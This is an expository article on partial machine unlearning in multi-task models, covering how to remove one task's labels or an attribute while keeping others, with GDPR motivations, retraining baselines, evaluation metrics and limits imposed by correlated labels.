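# Partial Unlearning in Multi-Task Models: Removing Some Attributes or Tasks and Keeping the Rest

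## What partial unlearning asks for

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training data's influence from a model. Most unlearning research treats each training example, such as a photograph or a customer record, as a unit to be removed entirely or not at all. Partial unlearning applies to models that learn several things from each example, and it aims to remove one of those things and keep the others. For example, a gym might use one photograph of a member to train a model both to recognise her at the door and to identify squats. If she objects only to the face recognition, the gym would like to remove what the model learned about her face and keep what it learned about squats.

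### Unlearning and the models it applies to

Deleting the photograph from a database is easy, but a trained model keeps no such record to delete. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time. Each adjustment affects the ones that follow, so no parameter corresponds to a single person. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2022) compares the result to lossy data compression, but notes that attackers have still recovered private information from trained models.

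Unlearning is usually judged against a model that never learned from the data in question. *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines this standard formally. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full training set, $D_u$ the part to remove and $D_r$ the remainder. Training from scratch on the remainder gives $A(D_r)$, the retrained reference. An unlearning procedure starts from the existing model $A(D)$ and succeeds if nobody can distinguish its result from $A(D_r)$. Retraining meets this definition trivially, but the field exists because retraining is slow and takes a lot of compute.

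Exact unlearning keeps the guarantee of full retraining but takes less compute. In SISA, an early and very simple scheme, the developer splits the training set into $N$ separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model that saw it, using roughly $1/N$ of the compute needed for full retraining. Liu (2024) explains in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that this is attractive because the procedure itself proves the deletion, since the other models never trained on the deleted example. The drawback is that large models benefit from learning from all the data together.

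Approximate unlearning edits the trained model's parameters directly, aiming to bring the model close to the retrained reference. A typical recipe takes some steps that worsen the model on the data to remove and others that restore its performance on the rest. This is quick but carries no guarantee. Liu describes a 2023 competition on face images in which entrants had to match a secret set of retrained models. On the organisers' scale, retraining scored about 0.19, the winning entry about 0.12, and a crude baseline that only worsened the model on the forgotten faces about 0.06. Even on a small network, the winner closed a little under half the gap between the baseline and retraining.

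A multi-task model produces several kinds of output from one input. The common design has a shared backbone, a stack of layers that turns the input into an internal description for all the tasks, and a task head for each task, a small final part that turns the description into that task's answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning*, used one backbone with three heads for photographs of indoor scenes: one head marked out the objects, another estimated depth, and another estimated which way each surface faced. Training such a model means choosing parameters $\theta$ that minimise

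$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\lambda_t\,\ell_{i,t}(\theta),$$

where $\ell_{i,t}$ is the model's error on example $i$ for task $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the weight that the developer gives to the task. The same $\theta$ appears in every term. Each label therefore leaves a trace in layers on which the other tasks depend. Developers want this, because related tasks can help one another, especially where data for one of them is scarce. For partial unlearning it is the central difficulty.

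Cutting off the identification head would not solve the gym's problem. That head also serves every member who has not objected, and the backbone would keep whatever it had learned from the objector's name. Huang and colleagues raise the second problem against a related proposal to give each task its own removable add-on module, since information about the task may remain in the backbone after the module is removed.

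### Examples by tasks

A partial request removes supervision, meaning the label or target that a training example supplies for one task. The supervision in a multi-task dataset forms a grid, with a row for each example and a column for each task. Huang and colleagues define a request by choosing a set of rows, $X_f$, and a set of columns, $T_f$. The forget set $D_f$ is the supervision in both a chosen row and a chosen column. The rest is the retain set, which they divide into three parts by what each shares with the forget set.

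One of their own illustrations is an image that a developer removes from person identification for privacy reasons and keeps for action recognition. For a member named Anna, with one photograph in the training data, the grid looks like this:

| | Person identification | Action recognition |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's photograph** | "Anna": the forget set, $D_f$ | "squatting": same example, other task, $D_r^{\text{task}}$ |
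| **All other photographs** | other members' names: other examples, same task, $D_r^{\text{inst}}$ | their actions: other examples, other task, $D_r^{\text{clean}}$ |

Suppose the gym has 10,000 photographs with two labels each, and one of the 20,000 labels must go. The lower cells of the table hold 9,999 labels each, and the upper right cell holds one, "squatting", which comes from the same pixels as the name that has to go. An average over everything retained would barely change if the model lost that one label, which is a good reason to keep the retained cells separate. Damage to the upper right cell is task-level interference, a change in the retained tasks on the examples whose other supervision the developer removed. Damage to the lower left cell is instance-level interference, a change in the forgotten task on examples that should have kept it.

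Anna's photograph stays in the training set. The retrained reference for her request learns from 19,999 labels, one of which is attached to a picture of her face. Partial unlearning removes what the model learned from her name, but the resulting model has still been trained on her photograph.

The grid also shows how partial unlearning relates to more familiar problems. If a request covers every task, the right-hand column disappears, leaving ordinary unlearning of whole examples, which Huang and colleagues call full-task unlearning. If it covers every example, the bottom row disappears and the model loses a whole task. All four cells are filled only when a request covers only some of the examples and only some of the tasks.

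The scheme simplifies by treating every request as a rectangle, with the same tasks removed from each chosen example. If Anna withdraws from identification and another member, Ben, withdraws from action recognition, the forget set is two cells on a diagonal, and a rectangle drawn around them would also include two cells that should be kept. A developer can handle the two requests one at a time, but together they make the division of the remaining labels less clear, because Anna's action label shares an example with one forgotten label and a task with the other.

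### Four different requests

Researchers speak of unlearning a task, a label, a class, a feature or an attribute, but these terms are sometimes interchangeable and not always used consistently. At least four requests should be distinguished, because a method that works for one may be useless for another.

Anna's request concerns **one task's labels on chosen examples**. The gym still wants a system that recognises people well. The system may continue to recognise Anna if other labelled photographs of her remain.

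A developer may instead want to remove **a whole task on all examples**, as when the gym permanently stops using face recognition. The model should then lose its ability to recognise faces, which Anna's request leaves in place. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a home-care robot that has learned to assist a patient and should drop this behaviour once the patient recovers. They warn that when a model has learned its tasks in sequence, removing one can degrade the rest in a domino effect. Huang and colleagues mention the whole-task case only in a footnote.

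Another request is to remove **one output label of a classifier**, a model that assigns inputs to categories. In face recognition, each person can be a category, so someone who opts out is asking the operator to delete a category within a single task. If the classifier must give exactly one answer, it will assign the removed person's photographs to somebody else unless the operator lets it answer "unknown". A multi-label classifier, which can tag one image as both "person" and "bicycle", is closer to a multi-task model. Each tag is in effect a small yes-or-no task, so it can have its own column in the grid. But the tags often share even the final layer, so there may be no separate heads to modify.

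The hardest request to define is to remove **an attribute that was never a label**. In *Efficient Attribute Unlearning*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2022) consider a face recognition system that has learned whether people wear glasses, or their age range, although its task is only to identify them. No column of the grid holds this information, so there is no cell to delete. Guo and colleagues observe that a person's age can't be separated from their face the way one training image can be separated from another, because attributes are embedded in the input and interact during training in ways that are hard to trace.

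This undermines the usual standard of success, which is retraining without the unwanted information. A developer can retrain without Anna's name by leaving out one label, but retraining without age would require photographs of faces that show no age. Guo and colleagues define the target as what the model would have learned from its internal features if the unwanted ones were removed, which presupposes the separation that unlearning is trying to achieve. They also assume that someone has already labelled the attribute, so it was "never a label" only in the sense that it was never a label for the model's own task.

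Attributes are easier to remove from tabular data. Li and colleagues imagine a credit-assessment service that must unlearn applicants' marital status or religion to prevent bias. If marital status is a field in the data, the developer can delete the field and retrain, though the model may still infer it from the other fields. Nguyen and colleagues cite COMPAS, software that American courts have used in parole decisions. It tended to give African-American offenders higher risk scores than white offenders, although ethnicity was not among its inputs.

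The term "multi-task" can be misleading. Some papers use it for a model with a single task, only because forgetting and keeping are two training objectives.

### Why anyone would ask

Data protection law gives the clearest reason for partial unlearning because it ties permission to purposes. Under Article 6 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, official text on EUR-Lex), a person consents to processing "for one or more specific purposes". Recital 32, in the explanatory preamble (available in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*), adds that consent should cover each purpose when there are several. Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be free if people cannot consent separately to different operations where separate consent would be appropriate. Article 7 lets them withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. A member who could agree to identification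 and action recognition separately can presumably withdraw consent for either one.

The legal status of the gym's photograph also depends on how it is used. Under recital 51, a photograph counts as biometric data only when it is processed by technical means that allow unique identification. Article 9 forbids using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. If Anna withdraws her consent, identifying her may become unlawful, while action recognition may remain lawful on another ground.

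Huang and colleagues give a similar commercial example, in which a company removes a customer's interaction from its recommendation system but keeps it for fraud detection. The GDPR also distinguishes between these uses. Recital 47 recognises processing strictly necessary to prevent fraud as a legitimate interest. Article 21 lets anyone object to direct marketing, after which the company may no longer process the data for that purpose. If the recommendations count as direct marketing, the customer can therefore stop the company from using the data for them, but the company may still have a legal basis for using it to detect fraud.

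The law does not necessarily require partial unlearning. When someone withdraws consent, Article 17 grants erasure only if no other legal ground for the processing remains, and the withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. The gym could argue that it finished training on Anna's name before she objected, and that it only needs to stop the system from announcing her at the door. Whether this is enough depends largely on whether the model still contains her personal data.

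The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR across Europe, addressed that question in general terms in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It accepted that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and concluded that regulators must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If a developer trained on personal data unlawfully, regulators may order it to erase the offending part of the dataset or, where that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. In deciding, they may consider remedies such as retraining, as well as technical and financial feasibility. They would presumably be less likely to order the whole dataset or model erased if the developer had a credible way to remove one use of the data.

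The Board also lists unlearning among the extra safeguards a developer might offer people who report that a model has reproduced their data. But it expressly left several matters out of its analysis, including the two that Anna's case depends on: the special categories of data that include biometric identifiers, and whether one purpose is compatible with another. A fair number of people might raise such cases, since erasure is among the most frequently exercised data protection rights, according to the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026).

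Developers have their own reasons to want unlearning. Liu distinguishes access revocation, in which people take back data they had in effect lent, from model correction, in which a developer repairs a model that has learned something undesirable. Correction matters more now that one large model does the work of many specialised ones, because a developer can no longer remove a bad ability by retiring the small model that had it. For example, a developer who removes the recipe for napalm from a language model still wants it to keep the rest of its chemistry knowledge.

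The two motives require different evidence. Revocation may require proof that the data's influence has gone, while good test performance may be enough for correction. Corrections also tend to come without a list of cells to delete. Liu asks whether unlearning Joe Biden would entail unlearning the colour of Biden's cat, and until somebody decides such questions, the boundary between what to forget and what to keep is undefined.

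A blunter option is to remove the whole example. This leaves less doubt about what information the model retains, and it may be the sensible choice for a single photograph among thousands. But unlearning many examples reduces a model's performance whatever the method, so this option becomes worse as requests accumulate. It also removes more than Anna asked for, which could work against her if she uses the camera system to check her squat.

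### A short history

Researchers have studied machine unlearning under that name since about 2015, and for most of that time they focused on removing whole examples and whole classes. In 2022 Guo and colleagues introduced the term "attribute unlearning" and said that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to study unlearning at that level. That claim needs qualifying, because Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Warnecke and others that removes features or labels shared by many examples. Guo and colleagues added the case of attributes embedded in images.

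Two years later, Li and colleagues still listed unlearning for features and tasks as a future direction for the field, saying that existing methods handled only requests about examples and classes. Their example was an AI tutor that should forget the teaching strategies it had tailored to one student once the course was over. They classed this as task unlearning, though it could equally be a request to delete one student's data from a task that continues for everyone else. The grid makes this ambiguity visible, but it dates only from May 2026, when Huang and colleagues formally defined multi-task unlearning, distinguished full-task from partial-task requests and tested a method on two image benchmarks. The definition is only months old, and much of the relevant evidence comes from related work on multi-task training, multi-label classifiers, recommender systems and language models.

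## What a partly unlearned model should look like

To judge whether partial unlearning has worked, a developer needs to compare the resulting model with a standard. Several standards are reasonable, and a model can pass one and fail another. Suppose the gym's model has one head that identifies members and another that estimates their age. Anna's photograph has two labels, "Anna" and "34", and she wants the gym to remove her name from the model and keep her age.

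Choi and Na (2023), in *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks*, released data of this kind, with more than 13,000 photographs of faces from South Korea, each labelled with an age band and a number identifying the person. They trained their model only to estimate age and used the numbers to choose whose photographs to remove. Their experiments therefore remove whole examples, but the two labels would also allow a request like Anna's.

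### Four targets for one photograph

The gym could aim for a model retrained without Anna's name, without her photograph, or without the identification task. It could also aim for a model whose internal representation does not reveal who is in a photograph, regardless of how the gym trained it.

| Target | Does it learn from Anna's photograph? | Can it name other members? | Can it name Anna? |
|---|---|---|---|
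| Retrained without her name | Yes, for age | Yes | Possibly, if other photographs carry her name |
| Retrained without her photograph | No | Yes | Possibly, if other photographs carry her name |
| Retrained without identification | Yes, for age | No | No, but the backbone may still reveal who she is |
| Identity unreadable from the representation | It may or may not | No | No |

If only Anna's name is removed from the training data, her photograph stays, so the age head should do about as well on it as on any other training photograph. Removing the photograph means the age head doesn't train on Anna either, which can make the model worse at estimating age. When Choi and Na retrained without the people chosen to be forgotten, accuracy at guessing the age band of new faces fell from 59.5% to 48.8%.

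The backbone of a model retrained without an identification task can still reveal people's identities. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to classify faces by gender, using photographs of 500 people. They then trained a second classifier to identify people from the network's last internal layer. Its accuracy was 33.65%, compared with 1.42% for guessing, although the network had been trained without names. The more effective of two methods for hiding identity during training reduced identification accuracy to 10.61% and gender accuracy by about one percentage point, but a better attack raised identification accuracy to 16.40%.

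The right target depends on what the person is asking for. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept they represent. If the gym has twenty named photographs of Anna and she lists one, the system will probably still recognise her after untraining. If she lists all twenty, the two goals coincide. A member who says "forget my name" presumably means all of their photographs.

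A request can also be narrower than any label the model uses. In *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to make a classifier forget the boys and girls in its broad "people" category. A model retrained without the children still has the category, but its accuracy on children should fall well below its accuracy on adults. Two common unlearning methods tended to change both accuracies together, because the original model had learned similar features for everyone in the category.

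### Why a retrained model may still predict the removed label

The retrained reference for Anna's request need not get her name wrong. Triantafillou and colleagues explain why with a memorisation score, which compares models trained with and without example $i$:

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ included}]-\Pr[f(x_i)=y_i \mid i \text{ left out}].$$

Here $x_i$ is the input, $y_i$ its label and $f$ the trained model. A photograph of a cat mislabeled "chair" has a high score, because no model would give that answer without having trained on it. An ordinary photograph of a cat has a low score, because the model can learn to label it correctly from the other cats in the data. Matching the retrained reference means removing only this difference. If the difference is close to zero, a deletion request should leave the model almost unchanged.

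Huang and colleagues give an example from image classification. Their original model scored 1.000 on the photographs they later chose to forget, and the model retrained without those photographs still scored 0.913 on them. The retrained model scored 0.906 on photographs that neither model had trained on. It therefore classified the forgotten photographs about as well as new ones, and its scores on both were high.

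Generalisation can survive a large fall in accuracy. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) retrained a classifier of everyday images, and its accuracy on the forgotten data fell from 84% to 33%. They also had each model produce a list of candidate labels, calibrated to contain the right one about 95% of the time. On forgotten data, the rate at which the right label was missing from the list hardly changed, from 0.06 before retraining to 0.08 after. However, a less certain model can keep the right label on its list by making the list longer, which weakens this evidence that generalisation survived.

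The second reason, specific to partial requests, is that the retained labels may carry information about the removed one. No method can completely remove a label while keeping another that implies it. In Anna's case, the "left out" models in the formula would still train on her photograph for age. If she were the only member over eighty, and other photographs carried her name, the features that reveal her age would almost be enough to name her.

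It therefore matters whether the reference model was trained on the photograph. Huang and colleagues report a single retrained model for all their requests on indoor scenes. On the forgotten images, it did worse than the original at marking out objects (0.76 against 0.93), estimating depth (0.69 against 0.86) and estimating the direction of surfaces (0.58 against 0.67). If only the object labels had been removed, the retrained model should have kept most of its accuracy on the other two tasks. They therefore seem to have retrained without the images altogether, and to have used that model to judge the forgotten task in partial requests as well. Their overall measure, the Unlearning Impact Score, avoids part of the problem by comparing performance on the remaining tasks with that of the original model. But the target for the forgotten task may be too low, because the right reference would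 still have been trained on those images for the other tasks.

Alkhatib and colleagues would give up the retrained reference altogether. They propose two conditions on a model's outputs, where the developer decides which outputs are acceptable:

$$P_r(\text{acceptable})\ge 1-\alpha,\qquad P_f(\text{unacceptable})\ge\beta.$$

The first probability is over data like the retain set and the second over data like the forget set. The word "unacceptable" is confusing because, on the forget set, it describes what the developer wants, such as the model failing to give the right label. For Anna, the rule might be that the system names her in at most 1% of new photographs while it identifies other members as well as before. She could understand this guarantee more easily than a statement about the distance between two sets of parameters.

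They also point out that a developer can forge evidence of retraining. Under certain assumptions, a training log that omits the deleted data can lead to exactly the same parameters as one that includes it. So even with exact unlearning, somebody still has to check that the developer followed the procedure.

But a rule about outputs does not address Anna's question, because the gym could satisfy it with a filter that blocks her name and leaves the parameters unchanged. *Position* (2026), a paper about the use of the term "unlearning" for language models, argues more generally that changing a model's behaviour can be useful but is not equivalent to removing the influence of a specified set of data. Alkhatib and colleagues accept that data protection rights mostly concern processing, so guarantees about outputs may not be enough in law. Their guarantee is also difficult to apply in practice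 here, because it needs a sample of the data to be forgotten and Anna's forget set is one label on one photograph.

### Attributes that were never labels

Retraining helps even less with hidden attributes, such as age in a system trained only to recognise faces. *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that represent each user as a list of numbers learned from the items the user has chosen. Simple classifiers can infer attributes such as gender from these numbers, although gender was not in the training data. Retraining would use the same data and could produce the same leak, so Chen and colleagues mark retraining as "not applicable".

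Leaving whole groups of people out of the training data may not help either. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then tried to infer race from the classifiers' internal representations of new faces. They were right 61% to 62% of the time, about as often as with a classifier trained on all the races, compared with 43% for guessing. The features that separate one face from another were enough to infer race.

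For a hidden attribute, the usable target is a representation from which an attacker cannot infer the attribute. Whether a model meets this target depends on the attacker. Chen and colleagues test their method by giving an attacker the representations and attributes of 80% of users and having it predict the attributes of the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues note that such methods may guarantee removal only against a particular kind of attacker, such as a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted features. A stronger attacker might still recover the attribute.

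### Retraining can change which features a model uses

Unlearning can require a model to gain features as well as lose them. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove that removing data can make a retrained model learn a feature that the original lacked.

Their example has two groups of data. A share $1-\varepsilon$ will stay and a share $\varepsilon$ will go. Each input contains a number $s$ and a pair of numbers $\tilde z$, and the label $y$ is either $1$ or $-1$. The pair comes from $z=(z_1,z_2)$, whose entries are each $1$ or $-1$ at random:

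| Group | Label $y$ | Shortcut $s$ | Pair $\tilde z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | $z_1z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,z$ |
| Forgotten | $-z_1z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,z$ |

The number $s$ is a shortcut, because its sign always gives the label. The pair carries an XOR feature, meaning that its two entries together determine the label but neither predicts it alone. In the retained group the label is $1$ when the entries have the same sign, and in the forgotten group it is $1$ when they differ. Each group's pull on the XOR feature is its share of the data times the squared size of the pair. The two pulls are $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ in opposite directions, so they cancel exactly.

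A small network trained on everything therefore learns only the shortcut. Once the developer deletes the forgotten group, nothing cancels the XOR feature. The shortcut still works perfectly on the remaining data, but the network's XOR terms reinforce themselves as they grow, so in the long run they outweigh the shortcut completely. This happens however small $\varepsilon$ is, but the forgotten examples must have unusually large pairs, about ten times the size of the others at $\varepsilon=0.01$. The proof shows that a tiny deletion can change a model's features, but not that typical deletions do.

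Dolgova and colleagues then ask whether approximate unlearning can make the same switch. One method trains the original model on the forgotten examples with random labels. The ratio of the shortcut's strength to that of the XOR feature then settles at

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon},$$

whereas under retraining it goes to zero. With 1% of the data deleted, the shortcut ends up about fifty times as strong as the XOR feature. Adding ordinary training on the retained data does not change this limit. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the model to increase its error on the forgotten data, does eventually reach the same balance as retraining. But when the XOR terms start small enough or the shortcut is strong enough, it takes almost as long as retraining from scratch, which removes the reason for using it.

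A model can have the wrong features and still give the right answers, at least until someone trains it further. Suppose an unlearned model and a retrained one give identical outputs, and a developer trains the head of each for one step on example $x_i$. The output for another example $x_j$ then changes in proportion to $\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)$, the similarity of the two examples in the model's internal representation $\phi$. If this similarity differs between the models, their outputs separate after that step. For instance, if the gym's unlearned model still represents two photographs of Anna as nearly the same, training the head to name her in one could make it name her in the other.

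To see whether this happens in practice, Dolgova and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They removed 20 of the classes and trained 20 copies of each model. They looked for features that recurred across the retrained copies and measured how much of these features each unlearned model lacked. They also froze each backbone and trained a new head to recognise the flowers in another dataset, Flowers-102. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Its "missing features" column shows their measure on the flower images, where zero means nothing is missing.

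| Method | Retained classes | Forgotten classes | Missing features | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.000 | 90.29 |
| Influence unlearning (estimates the effect of the deleted data) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.050 | 89.69 |
| Representation unlearning (changes internal features directly) | 100.0 | 2.8 | 0.079 | 85.61 |
| LTD (an earlier method by two of the same researchers) | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.099 | 85.49 |
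| SalUn (changes only the most relevant parameters) | 94.9 | 0.9 | 0.134 | 80.40 |
| Fine-tuning (trains further on retained data) | 94.1 | 0.3 | 0.139 | 79.62 |
| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent plus training on retained data) | 97.2 | 0.0 | 0.144 | 84.44 |
| AMUN (an adversarial method) | 93.7 | 2.1 | 0.151 | 78.00 |
| Random labels | 93.3 | 0.4 | 0.160 | 75.46 |

Seven of the eight methods brought accuracy on the forgotten classes close to zero, but none closely recovered the retrained model's features. Some left the features near those of the original model, and others moved them away without bringing them near those of the retrained one. The eighth method, influence unlearning, did not make the model forget anything. Its model transferred best to flowers because it had barely changed from the original.

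The flower results are better evidence of damage than of a failure to learn new features. The original model scored 89.71% on Flowers-102, so it already had nearly everything the task needed, and most of the methods destroyed some of it. The methods that did worst on flowers also tended to lose accuracy on the retained classes, which also suggests damage. When Dolgova and colleagues put the missing retrained features back into the SalUn model, it recovered most of its lost accuracy on flowers. Adding random features did not have this effect, which makes the loss of specific features a more convincing cause.

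Similar mismatches appeared with another type of network, including in a test that deleted only 4.64% of the images. When one class was removed from a dataset of house numbers, most methods produced models that stayed close to the original.

All these experiments used single-task classifiers and removed images along with their labels, so applying their results to partial unlearning is an inference. If unlearning can damage a backbone for a new flower task, it can plausibly damage one for an age head that already depends on it. Removing many names might also change which features a retrained model would use to estimate age, and then erasing the old features would not be enough. But the backbone would still be trained on the same faces with their age labels, which might keep its features from changing. Retraining without one name among thousands of labels would probably change very little.

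### Measuring what the model has forgotten

**Accuracy** is the most common measure, usually reported on the forgotten, retained and unseen data. Accuracy on the forgotten data should match that of the retrained reference, rather than simply be low. If retraining is impractical, accuracy on unseen data gives a rough estimate of this target. A partial request needs separate figures for names and ages on the affected photographs. If age accuracy on them falls to its level on photographs of strangers, the method has probably removed the effect of the whole photograph. The prediction for a single label is either right or wrong, so a useful figure requires many forgotten labels or many training runs.

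Accuracy is also weak evidence about the backbone. Dolgova and colleagues replaced each model's head with a new one trained only on the retained classes. Because the new head had never learned to predict the forgotten classes, accuracy on them was zero for every method, including influence unlearning, which had scored 100% with its old head.

**Membership inference** tests whether an attacker can tell that an example was in the training data. Choi and Na train a classifier to separate forgotten faces from unseen ones by the size of the model's error on each. The forgetting score is the classifier's accuracy minus 0.5, so zero means the attacker can only guess. Their original age model scored 0.214 and the retrained one scored 0.045. Since retraining did not reach zero, a method that scores below it has not necessarily forgotten better. On a second dataset, which contains celebrity faces,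 one method scored 0.015 and retraining scored 0.044. Even if an attack fails, a stronger one might work.

For Anna, a membership inference attack should use errors in identification, because her photograph is still in the training set for age. An attacker who detects it through the age head has not found a fault. Huang and colleagues run the attack on each task separately. Membership inference is the wrong test if the aim is to remove a whole concept. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that an attacker may fail to detect the examples listed for removal while the model still has the concept from other examples.

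Probes test what can still be read from a model's internal representation. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed one class from image classifiers and trained a linear probe on the last layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, an image collection with ten classes, the random-label method reduced the model's own accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but the probe still recognised 92% of its images. The same probe recognised 77% on a model retrained without the class, because features that tell the other classes apart also work on a class the model has never seen. A high probe score alone therefore does not show that unlearning failed.

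On CIFAR-100, the probe recognised 85% of the forgotten class in the retrained model, more than in the original (75%) or any of the unlearned models. If any readable information counted as a failure, the retrained model would therefore do worst. Probes directly test whether an attribute is readable, but for a deleted label, only a difference from the retrained model suggests that something of the label remains, and that difference can have other causes.

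**The speed of relearning** is how much further training a model needs to recover what it lost. Fast recovery may mean that the original information is still there, but Gao and colleagues consider this measure unsuitable because performance on forgotten data is so easy to recover. The retrained model needs the same test for comparison, since it may also learn quickly from general features. In a partial request, it also has the advantage of having trained on the same photographs for another task.

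Dolgova and colleagues measure relearning by training a new head on the retained data and half the forgotten examples, then testing it on all the forgotten examples. Representation unlearning came closest to retraining on the usual accuracies, but on this test it had one of the largest gaps from retraining. A single retrained model can be a poor baseline for such comparisons. With one type of network, Dolgova and colleagues found that separately retrained models differed so much on a standard similarity measure that a model unlearned with AMUN looked as close to a retrained model as another retrained model did.

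## When the attributes themselves are correlated

Sometimes a retained label implies a label that must be removed, so the removed label can still be inferred. In other cases the two labels are only correlated, and hiding one reduces accuracy on the other. Both limits come from the data, so a better unlearning algorithm cannot remove them.

### When one label implies another

Both image collections in the experiments of Huang and colleagues contain labels of this kind. On PASCAL, a collection of everyday photographs, their model learned to name the kinds of object in a picture and to draw a labeled box around each object. If a developer removes the label "dog" from a picture but keeps the boxes, anyone can still recover it from a box marked "dog". Removing the boxes but keeping the label does remove information, because the label doesn't give the dog's location.

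NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, has a similar dependence between depth and surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face. A Kinect sensor measured the depth but not the normals. *Cross-Task Affinity Learning for Multitask Dense Scene Predictions* (2024) notes that the dataset doesn't include normals and that the substitutes it used have gaps in the same places as the depth maps. Eigen and Fergus (2014), in *Predicting Depth, Surface Normals and Semantic Labels*, computed normals from the depth readings, and later multi-task work such as *Multi-task Learning with 3D-Aware Regularization* (2023) used their normals.

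The calculation is simple. The depth at each pixel gives a point in three-dimensional space. For each point, the program takes the neighbouring points $p_1,\dots,p_k$, whose average is $\bar p$, and fits the plane that passes closest to them. The normal is the direction perpendicular to that plane, which in the usual least-squares form is

$$n=\arg\min_{\|n\|=1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(n\cdot(p_j-\bar p)\big)^2 .$$

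If a developer removes an image's normals but keeps its depth map, the normals can still be computed from the depth map. Removing the depth map and keeping the normals would be more effective, because a wall facing the camera has the same normals at two metres as at four.

The recomputed normals may not match the deleted ones exactly. In *Floors are Flat*, Hickson, Raveendran and colleagues (2019) describe two common ways to compute normals for NYUv2. One smooths away small objects, and the other leaves flat walls looking rough. They got better results by averaging the normals over regions that the object labels marked as the same kind of flat surface, such as a wall or floor. A network trained on these normals had an average error of 14.7 degrees, compared with 27.5 degrees for one trained on a standard version. These normals depend on two other tasks' labels, so a developer would have to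 consider both before claiming that the information was gone.

When labels depend on each other, a model's predictions of them may not depend on each other in the same way. Eigen and Fergus found that predicting surface normals directly worked considerably better than calculating them from the network's own predicted depth. A model that forgets normals could therefore lose some skill, even though the retained depth labels contain the same information.

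Retraining does not solve the problem, since the retrained model still learns from the depth map. The developer can either extend the request to the depth map or promise only that the model no longer learns from the normals directly. The weaker promise may be enough when the purpose is to correct a mistake. For example, if somebody labelled a picture of a dog "cat", the box marked "dog" would contradict that label, and deleting the label would remove the error.

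The dependence between attributes also adds to the doubt about the reference model that Huang and colleagues used, which apparently never saw the forgotten images. A model that kept an image's depth map should predict its normals better than a model that never saw the image.

### Labels that tend to go together

Most related labels do not determine one another. Suppose that 30% of the gym's members over fifty lift free weights, and 80% of its younger members do. The gym wants to predict who lifts, perhaps to plan its equipment, without revealing anyone's age group. Let $A$ be the age group and $Y$ the label for lifting. They would be independent if knowing one did not change the probabilities of the other, that is, if $P(A=a,Y=y)=P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)$ for every combination. Mutual information measures how far they are from independence:

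$$I(A;Y)=\sum_{a,y}P(a,y)\log_2\frac{P(a,y)}{P(a)\,P(y)}=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of $Y$, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin, and $H(Y\mid A)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after learning $A$. Mutual information is zero only when the variables are independent. When one label determines the other, as depth determines the normals, no uncertainty about the second remains, so the mutual information equals the second label's entropy.

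If the gym has equal numbers of older and younger members, 55% of them lift and $H(Y)$ is about 0.99 bits. Knowing the age group reduces this to about 0.80 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.19 bits. That is enough for someone who knows only whether each member lifts to guess their age group correctly 75% of the time, by guessing "younger" for the lifters and "older" for the rest.

### Errors that no method can avoid

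Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated a minimum price for hiding such an attribute. They were studying fairness, where a developer may want a model to give positive answers to two groups at the same rate. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the base rates, the shares of each group for which the true label is positive. If the prediction $\hat Y$ is independent of the group, then

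$$\text{Err}_0+\text{Err}_1\ \ge\ |p_0-p_1|,$$

where $\text{Err}_0$ and $\text{Err}_1$ are the shares of wrong predictions in the two groups.

The proof takes only a few steps. Independence means that the model gives positive answers to the same share $q$ of both groups. Within a group, the share of positive answers can differ from the true share only if some answers are wrong, so $\text{Err}_0\ge|p_0-q|$ and $\text{Err}_1\ge|p_1-q|$. Adding the two gives

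$$\text{Err}_0+\text{Err}_1\ \ge\ |p_0-q|+|q-p_1|\ \ge\ |p_0-p_1|,$$

because going from $p_0$ to $p_1$ by way of $q$ cannot be shorter than going directly.

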